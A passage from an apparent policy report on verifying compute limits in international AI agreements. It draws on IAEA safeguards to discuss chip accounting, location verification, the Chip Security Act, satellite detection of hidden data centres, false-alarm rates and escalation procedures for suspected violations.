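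By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force. According to an EU statement to the IAEA's board in 2026, the agency has drawn the broader conclusion for 75 states and is still evaluating 63 others that have both a comprehensive agreement and the protocol. The evaluation takes time because the agency has to build up a picture of the whole country and resolve any inconsistencies, so being among the 63 is not an accusation. Japan's protocol came into force in 1999, and the agency first drew the conclusion for Japan in 2004. It first drew the conclusion for Morocco in its report on 2024.

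The agency no longer draws any conclusion for 13 states with very little nuclear material. These states still have an old form of agreement that suspends their duty to file an initial report and the agency's right to verify.

A compute inspectorate would probably need years to reach a broader conclusion of its own. Until then, it could report only on declared chips.

### What could replace environmental sampling

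Computation has no known close equivalent to the swipe sampling used in nuclear inspections, because it leaves little behind in the room except heat. An inspector who wiped the walls of an empty data hall would learn nothing about what had run there.

Chips themselves are the most useful trace, because they are hard to make and each can carry a serial number and a secret key. A verifier could therefore look for hidden sites by trying to account for every chip:

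missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips confirmed destroyed

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine how far this would work. They belong to the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from AI. They point out that production has bottlenecks besides TSMC, since only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. An agreement could require tracking each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre, and halting production wherever tracking was impossible.

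Existing chips are a much bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch had located facilities holding only 15% of the chips, though it worked from public sources and looked only for large sites.

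If a million missing chips were as fast as those in the example cluster and worked together at 40% utilisation, they could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours. Over 90 days, about 3,200 of them, or 0.016% of the world's stock, could do the same. Detecting a gap that small would take more accurate accounting than the 0.03% needed at the plutonium plant, but the accuracy would depend on complete records rather than precise scales.

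### Where the records fall short

Production records show who ordered a chip, but someone else may end up with it. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. The US tightened its controls on chip transfers in a November 2026 rule. Factories and packaging companies now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless the US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

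TSMC's records also leave out chips that other companies make. According to the Hindustan Times article *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, makes AI processors for Huawei on older machines, though industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%. An inventory that excluded this output would miss more chips every month.

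Export licences are a poor substitute for delivery records. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that by 11 May the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped as of May. A verifier who counted licences would have overstated China's stock by nearly 880,000 chips. If chips are resold and the register still lists the first buyer, the verifier will instead undercount the new owner's stock.

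Inspectors can test a register by choosing serial numbers at random and asking to see the chips. By the earlier sampling formula, they would need to check about 14,500 of the 20.2 million chips for a 90% chance of selecting at least one of 3,200 in a secret cluster. But a missing chip may have broken and been thrown away. If owners had thrown away 1% of all chips without recording it, the sample would include about 145 of those and perhaps two from the secret cluster. The register would work much better if owners had to return broken chips or let an inspector watch them being destroyed. Even then, inspectors could not tell from a failed serial-number check where the missing chip had gone.

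Estimates of smuggling show how uncertain these records are. Grunewald and Fist, in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* says the office of US Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each. At an assumed $25,000 per chip, eight deals of $100 million would cover 32,000 chips. Nvidia said in October 2026 that the chip diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with China's existing capacity.

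Both claims can be true. Even 140,000 smuggled chips are less than 1% of Epoch's world total. But 10,000 chips, the low estimate, could complete a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days if they were gathered in one cluster. Whether smuggled chips matter depends on how many one owner can bring together, which the smuggling estimates don't show.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check can reveal a diverted chip without a visit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the delay-based version. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip answers with a reply signed by its secret key. Because no signal travels faster than light,

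distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 1,200 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there, although it could be in Malaysia, Indonesia or Thailand. If the response takes 20 milliseconds, the limit rises to 3,000 km and the check no longer rules out Hainan. The chip may still be in Malaysia, because a busy network can also delay the response.

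*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, and recommended combining it with a central chip registry. The combination is important for finding undeclared sites because the registry would show which chips had stopped responding.

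Location checks give little information while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes. Data centres without an internet connection need inspections instead. The Foundation for American Innovation supports location checks but accepts that software versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. It still expects software versions to deter large smuggling projects, because a smuggler would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips.

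### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make sellers verify that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The approved version did not require companies to build location tracking or remote shut-off into their chips.

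The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require, as far as practicable, a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. The department would choose between on-site audits and location checks by signal. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that the text asks for "periodic" audits but doesn't require them to be random or at short notice. The objection is sound, since surprise matters here as much as in nuclear inspections.

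Companies disagree in public about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) adds that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September that signal-based checks were also the cheapest option. Nvidia has since made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for some foreign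 cloud companies.

The bill was not yet law on 3 December 2026. Negotiators were considering adding its text to the annual defence bill, and Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported including some chip restrictions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass as high as 65%. Foster plans a stricter proposal next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online.

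For a compute agreement, the act would be a useful source of inventory data about American chips abroad. It wouldn't cover chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't help China find an undeclared American cluster.

### Finding a data centre from outside

One way to find an undeclared facility is to look for its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-class chips give off about 10 megawatts of heat but fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Removing that much heat normally takes large cooling towers or chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of large towers beside a small building is unusual.

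| H100-class chips | Power | What a satellite can see | What a utility can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building | A large, steady load that could also be a factory or a cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | A load like that of a hospital or cold store |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Nothing to distinguish it from other mid-size customers |

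Satellite images are better than electricity records for finding undeclared 10 MW AI sites. A utility would notice the load, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that its size alone does not identify an AI site. They cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States alone. Utility records also cover only the power that the utility supplies, and a foreign verifier would need the utility's cooperation to see them. The two sources are most useful together, because electricity records may show unusual power use at a building that looks ordinary in satellite images.

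The evidence for the 10 MW limit is thin and comes largely from one image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. Nobody had tried to hide these sites either. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't rule out a deliberately concealed facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better than public research suggests.

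Other technical sources are less useful for searching. The distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network, so someone monitoring from outside sees only occasional transfers. Vibration and noise sensors can help confirm suspicions about a site, including an underground one, but they have to be close to it.

People who work at a hidden site may be the best source, because they could say what it is for. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which had passed the US Senate but not yet come to a vote in the House, would pay whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines resulting from their information and require an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The scheme concerns illegal exports and depends on someone paying a fine, so it would offer little to an engineer in a government's secret programme. Small sites also employ fewer people who might speak up.

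### How small a violation has to be found

One reason to think verifiers could find hidden compute is that few companies make chips. If those companies and their governments cooperated, no new chips would reach hidden sites, and verifiers would need to search only once, for chips that already existed when the agreement began. Those chips would age and break down. Anyone who gathered enough of them for a large run would need a large site, which satellites, sales records or staff might expose. To illustrate with invented figures, if these three sources independently had 50%, 40% and 30% chances of exposing a given site, at least one would expose it 79% of the time.

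The opposing case is that the stock of old chips is already large enough to matter, that owners may learn to train across many small sites, and that the amount of computation worth forbidding falls as algorithms improve. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detecting hidden capacity is the first part of verification to become unmanageable as thresholds fall. Tracking new chips and monitoring known ones become more expensive, but not unmanageable in the same way.

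How strong each case is depends mostly on the threshold. The agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. Here is what a secret run would need to reach various thresholds in one year, assuming 40% utilisation and 1 kilowatt per chip:

| Threshold in operations | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 79 | 0.08 MW |
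| 10^25 | 790 | 0.8 MW |
| 10^26 | 7,900 | 8 MW |
| 10^27 | 79,000 | 79 MW |

At a threshold of 10^27 FLOP, the optimists are probably right that a single hidden site would be large enough to find, at least while efficient training needs the chips to be close together. At the EU's figure of 10^25, a site could look like a hospital from the outside, so a verifier could not rule one out by looking and would depend almost entirely on chip records and informants.

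Better chip records could change that assessment. Epoch used public information. A verifier with the manufacturers' sales and repair records might reduce the million unexplained chips to a few thousand. If hundreds of thousands still remained, a low threshold would be unenforceable at the start of the agreement. Researchers could also test the satellite limit by having a team search for a known set of sites between 1 and 10 MW, mixed with hospitals and factories. They would then count the misses and false alarms.

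Experiments on training spread across many sites would show how long the higher thresholds remain safe. A hundred sites with 790 chips each could complete a run of 10^27 operations in a year only if they exchanged results quickly enough to maintain 40% utilisation. If slow connections cut utilisation to 4%, the owner would need a thousand such sites.

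## From an alarm to a finding of violation

Suppose the current probes on the example cluster raise an alarm on the fourth day of the cooling repairs, when the host has declared every chip idle. The verifier has a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't know whether the host has broken the agreement. Nuclear inspectors go through separate stages between a suspicious reading and a finding of violation, and a compute agreement would need to include such stages too.

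### Alarm, discrepancy, anomaly, non-compliance

Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, distinguishes discrepancies, which inspectors can readily resolve, from anomalies. An anomaly could indicate diversion or misuse of a facility, or could affect the IAEA's ability to draw a conclusion.

If an anomaly remains unresolved, it may reach the agency's Board of Governors, a body of member states. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board can act without proof of diversion, when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The most serious outcome is a finding of non-compliance, which the IAEA glossary defines as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. Carlson reads the term more narrowly, as a fundamental breach of the agreement, because the Board has to report non-compliance to the UN Security Council. Carlson is surprised that nobody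 has settled the definition.

| Stage | Example at the cluster | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A chip's signal passes the set level during the repairs | The instrument |
| Discrepancy | The log puts a chip in the wrong row, and a repair slip explains why | Inspectors |
| Anomaly | Thousands of chips look busy, and the host's explanation doesn't fit | Inspectors |
| Inability to verify | The host has deleted the records that would settle the matter | Inspectors report it, and a political body weighs it |
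| Non-compliance | The host broke the agreement | A political body |

### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that a chip's work differs from the work declared, so Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards. Like an anomaly, the alarm starts an investigation and may have an innocent cause, such as a mistake or a necessary change of plan.

Contractors who have just repaired a cooling pipe might run heavy calculations on the chips for an hour to see whether they overheat. If the host had declared the chips idle, the monitor would correctly raise an alarm, and a secret training run could produce the same one. The declaration would be incorrect, but nobody would have trained a model or tried to hide anything.

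Nuclear safeguards don't require inspectors to prove what a state intended. The glossary's definition of diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown". According to Carlson, the negotiators of the standard agreement recognised that inspectors were unlikely to find a finished weapon. The Board still needs evidence that diversion is more likely than not, because the usual standard in international fact-finding is the balance of probabilities.

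A compute agreement could similarly require the host to declare all work on its chips. Any undeclared work would then be a breach, whatever its purpose, and the cooling test would be a minor breach. This requirement wouldn't help with rules that depend on what a company has decided to do. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, calls this a "last mile" problem. Inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres fairly easily, but find it very hard to tell whether a company has switched off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research.

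### 2,400 alarms an hour

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.35 hours of idle time on one chip. If all 20,000 chips in the example cluster behaved the same way, the verifier would get about 2,400 false alarms an hour (20,000 ÷ 8.35), or about 860,000 over the 15 days of repairs. If each alarm took an inspector ten minutes to check, 400 inspectors would have to be on duty at all times.

One alarm is too few to estimate the alarm rate well. Kimpson's 95% upper limit of 0.6 alarms an hour would mean 12,000 an hour across the cluster. The equivalent lower limit is about 0.006, which would still mean about 120 an hour across the cluster.

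Improving the monitor on each chip would be a slow way to solve this. For a cluster of 20,000 chips to raise only one false alarm a week, each chip could raise one only about every 380 years. To show with 95% confidence that the monitors were that good, the verifier would have to watch all the chips for three weeks without a false alarm.

Counting how many chips are in alarm at the same time would be much easier. At 40% utilisation, a secret run of 10^25 operations during the repairs would need about 19,300 chips. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for at most about 0.1% of idle time, which would be about 20 chips at any moment. If the verifier investigated only when 200 chips were in alarm at once, false alarms would almost never trigger an investigation, and the secret run would trigger one immediately.

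This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent. A software update or a change in room temperature could alter the signal from every chip at once. To know how often this happens, the verifier would need to record many chips through several such changes.

### Why most alarms would be innocent

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose a verifier examines 1,000 quarterly declarations, and ten of them hide a violation. Its check catches 95% of violations and has a 5% false-alarm rate. It will raise an alarm for 9.5 of the ten false declarations, on average, and for 49.5 of the 990 honest ones. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an alarm is real is

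9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 49.5) = 16%

The verifier can then apply a second check to the declarations that raised an alarm. How much this helps depends on whether the two checks can go wrong for the same reason. In this table, the second check has the same error rates as the first:

| Checks that raised an alarm | False declarations | Honest declarations | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
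| Two, fully independent | 9.0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Two, with half the honest alarms due to a shared cause | 9.0 | 26 | 26% |
| Two, always wrong together | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |

Two independent alarms would be enough for a finding of violation on the balance of probabilities, but one is far from enough. If only one declaration in 1,000 hid a violation, however, the chance of a violation would be only 27% even after two independent alarms.

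Analysing the same probe's data again adds little independent evidence. Two probes that rely on the same reference recording will both be wrong if the recording is incomplete. Re-running the declared jobs from sealed records is more independent of the power signal, although a new software version could affect both checks by changing the power pattern and the rounding. A report from an employee would probably be more independent still, unless the employee had only heard about the alarm.

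Requiring both checks to agree also makes cheating easier, because the host only has to defeat one of them. In the example, requiring two independent checks to flag a violation lowers the detection rate from 95% to 90%. A host that had prepared for the re-run might evade detection much more often. A clean second check should therefore lower the verifier's suspicion without automatically ending the investigation.

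### Bit error, software fault or cheating

When the result of a re-run differs from the host's record, the verifier has to find out why. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and cites overconfident claims about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

Random hardware errors should explain very few mismatches. Baker and colleagues cite two studies of memory errors. One found at most about one error per billion hours of a device's operation, and the other found at most about 30. The example cluster runs for 43.2 million chip-hours a quarter, so if each chip counts as one device, these rates imply between 0.04 and 1.3 errors a quarter. The studies date from 2011 and 2015, and a modern AI chip contains many memory components, so the verifier would need current figures. But a host that attributed hundreds of mismatches to random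 errors would need to justify that explanation.

Baker and colleagues suggest repeating calculations that produce large mismatches. The result narrows down the cause:

| Cause | When the verifier repeats the re-run | Across many records |
|---|---|---|
| Bit error in the re-run | The mismatch disappears | Isolated cases |
| Bit error in the original job | The mismatch remains | Isolated cases, unrelated to the type of job |
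| Software fault or wrongly recorded version | The mismatch remains until the verifier uses the right version | Many jobs that used the same software |
| Cheating | The mismatch remains with every version the host supplies | Probably more cases where cheating frees a lot of capacity |

A host that knew this could spread out its false records so that they look like bit errors. The two sides could therefore use tests to agree on a normal error rate and investigate whenever the rate of mismatches exceeds it, even if each mismatch looks harmless.

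Cankaya wants the investigation to end reliably in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves open what procedure could achieve this. Such a reliable finding seems too much to ask for, because if the original chip has failed and its logs are gone, nobody may ever learn what happened. The nuclear rules allow a third outcome, in which the agency reports that it can't verify the declaration. An AI agreement should probably allow this too, with protection for honest hosts. Under the nuclear rules, the agency's Board must consider how much assurance the existing safeguards provide and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply more.

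### How an investigation could escalate

Baker and colleagues list increasingly forceful responses to ambiguous evidence. With an added deadline and a political decision, a procedure for the example cluster could go like this:

1. **The host explains.** It might produce the contractors' work order for the cooling test. Arms-control agreements have used standing commissions of experts to settle such questions before they become disputes.
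2. **The verifier re-checks.** It samples more chips, records and staff at the suspect site than it could afford to sample everywhere. This costs the host time too, which gives it a reason to keep good records.
3. **Access widens.** Tests that normally release only a pass or a fail may release more detail. More people may examine the host's material, starting with employees who already work with it. The verifier's own staff might eventually read the code, which would end its confidentiality.
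4. **A deadline runs out.** If the host hasn't resolved the anomaly by an agreed date, the verifier reports that it can't verify the declaration.
5. **A political body decides.** It hears the host, weighs the evidence and chooses a response.

Wider access reveals some of the host's secrets even if the host turns out to be innocent. Baker and colleagues warn that releasing a few kilobytes could expose algorithms or small amounts of data. A verifier that wanted those secrets would have a reason to keep finding anomalies, so the agreement should limit how much access each kind of evidence can justify.

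Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous violations, or penalties applied with some probability. These would deter a host from committing many small violations that each have a plausible excuse, but they would sometimes penalize honest hosts for faults they couldn't explain.

### Time to respond

For compute, the counterpart of the IAEA's conversion times is the time a cluster needs to reach the forbidden total:

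| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| Low-enriched uranium to bomb components | 3–12 months |
| Pure plutonium compounds to bomb components | 1–3 weeks |
| 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 14.5 days |
| 10^25 operations on 200,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 35 hours |
| 10^27 operations on 200,000 chips at 40% utilisation | 145 days |

A diplomatic procedure could finish before a run of 10^27 operations ended, but not before the end of a run that lasts 35 hours. A secret run on the example cluster falls in between. If the monitor raised an alarm at the start of the run, the host might have one day to explain, the verifier three days to re-check, and both sides a week to arrange wider access. Those steps would take 11 days, which would leave the political body three and a half days to decide before the run finished.

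*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes safeguards guidance that allows nuclear inspectors longer detection times in states where the IAEA has concluded that there is no undeclared material or activity. A compute inspectorate could relax its deadlines only if its thresholds were high enough that forbidden runs would take a long time.

Brundage compares this with the 2015 nuclear deal, which aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having a weapon if it decided to build one. Brundage thinks the equivalent time for AI could conceivably be hours, minutes or even seconds for some important changes, though the most dangerous activities might take months.

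Baker and colleagues' emergency option is a precautionary pause, in which the host switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation. If the example cluster were paused after four days, a secret run would have reached 2.8×10^24 operations, 28% of the EU threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, an H100 rental price that Baker and colleagues use elsewhere, the pause would cost about $960,000 a day. If hosts paused after a single alarm with a 16% chance of being real, five out of six pauses would affect honest hosts, compared with about one in five after two independent alarms. It would make sense to wait for the second alarm if it came within a day or two, and to pause only the suspect rows if possible.

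A pause also covers only the declared cluster, so a host that had already copied the half-trained model to a secret site could continue training it there.

### What the IAEA's Board does with unresolved cases

Carlson counts six states that the Board had found in non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. In two other cases of undeclared nuclear material or activities, South Korea in 2004 and Egypt in 2005–8, the Board regarded the breaches as very serious but did not find the states in non-compliance.

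A state that fails to declare something must show that it wasn't diverting material. The amount and quality of the material matter, as does any research that could help to build a weapon. In South Korea and Egypt, the problems included poor training and weak oversight. Carlson thinks an undeclared enrichment plant would be different, because the Board would conclude that diversion was the most likely explanation. By the same reasoning, carelessness might explain an unlisted job on 50 chips but would not easily explain an unlisted hall with 5,000.

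The Board made another finding against Iran on 12 June 2025. The agency had reported at the end of May that Iran had not given technically credible answers about nuclear material at undeclared locations. It linked three of these locations to a structured nuclear programme that Iran had run until the early 2000s, but had no credible indications that such a programme was still under way.

The Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures since 2019 to cooperate fully over the undeclared material and activities amounted to non-compliance. It added that the agency couldn't provide assurance that Iran's programme was entirely peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. The Board inferred a breach of the safeguards agreement from unexplained material and poor cooperation, without finding that Iran was building a bomb. This fits Carlson's view that a refusal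 to cooperate can justify a finding of non-compliance even when inspectors can't establish diversion.

Israel attacked Iran the next day. Brundage, writing during strikes on Iran, notes that hardly anyone doubted the agency's main conclusions, yet the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. A trusted inspection agency can narrow a dispute about the facts without settling how governments should respond.

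### Three inspections or seven

Governments also disagree about how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would need on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and the United States wanted seven, according to War on the Rocks. More inspections would give more assurance but also more opportunities for spying.

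Neither number came from a seismologist. Suppose (the figure is invented) that 100 tremors a year remained unexplained and inspectors picked which ones to visit at random. Here is their chance of visiting the site of at least one secret test:

| Secret tests in the year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 10 | 27% | 53% |

Seven inspections are clearly better but still leave a lot of doubt. Better instruments would have reduced the number of unexplained tremors, and inspectors could have concentrated on the most suspicious ones. But each government would still have had to decide for itself what chance of a secret test to accept. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that would have needed inspections.

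A compute agreement would have to settle the same question. Researchers can estimate how many anomalies a cluster will produce each quarter and how many a visit would resolve. The parties would still have to agree on how many visits to allow and how many anomalies to leave unexplained.

### Automatic triggers or accusations by states

Some arms-control agreements let one state demand an inspection of another. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that states tend not to use this right against a violator backed by a great power. They propose that anomalies in compute data should trigger inspections automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

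Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution 47.4% of the time, and these inspectors relied much more on remote monitoring. They propose combining continuous monitoring of sources such as power grids and cloud services with visits to sites where something looks wrong, but leave open how to set the triggers.

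The argument against automatic triggers is that a machine can't judge whether an odd reading justifies a diplomatic crisis. A government can weigh the reading against other intelligence before making an accusation, and it loses credibility if the accusation is wrong. Baker and colleagues' proposal that several parties approve any enforcement action would also rule out fully automatic penalties.

These positions are compatible if the automatic response to an alarm is only an inspection. Suppose an agreement covers 50 clusters, and each quarterly check has a 5% false-alarm rate. If every alarm led to an inspection, honest hosts would get about ten a year in total. Requiring a second, independent alarm would reduce that to about one every two years. Either number seems manageable, and inspections would carry less stigma if everyone knew that honest hosts also got them.

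A host that knew the trigger level could try to stay just below it, so the verifier would still need random visits. States should also keep the right to request an inspection, because they may have evidence that no monitor can collect, such as a defector's account of an undeclared site. Automatic penalties would be much riskier, since a fault in shared software could cause many honest hosts to be penalized at once.
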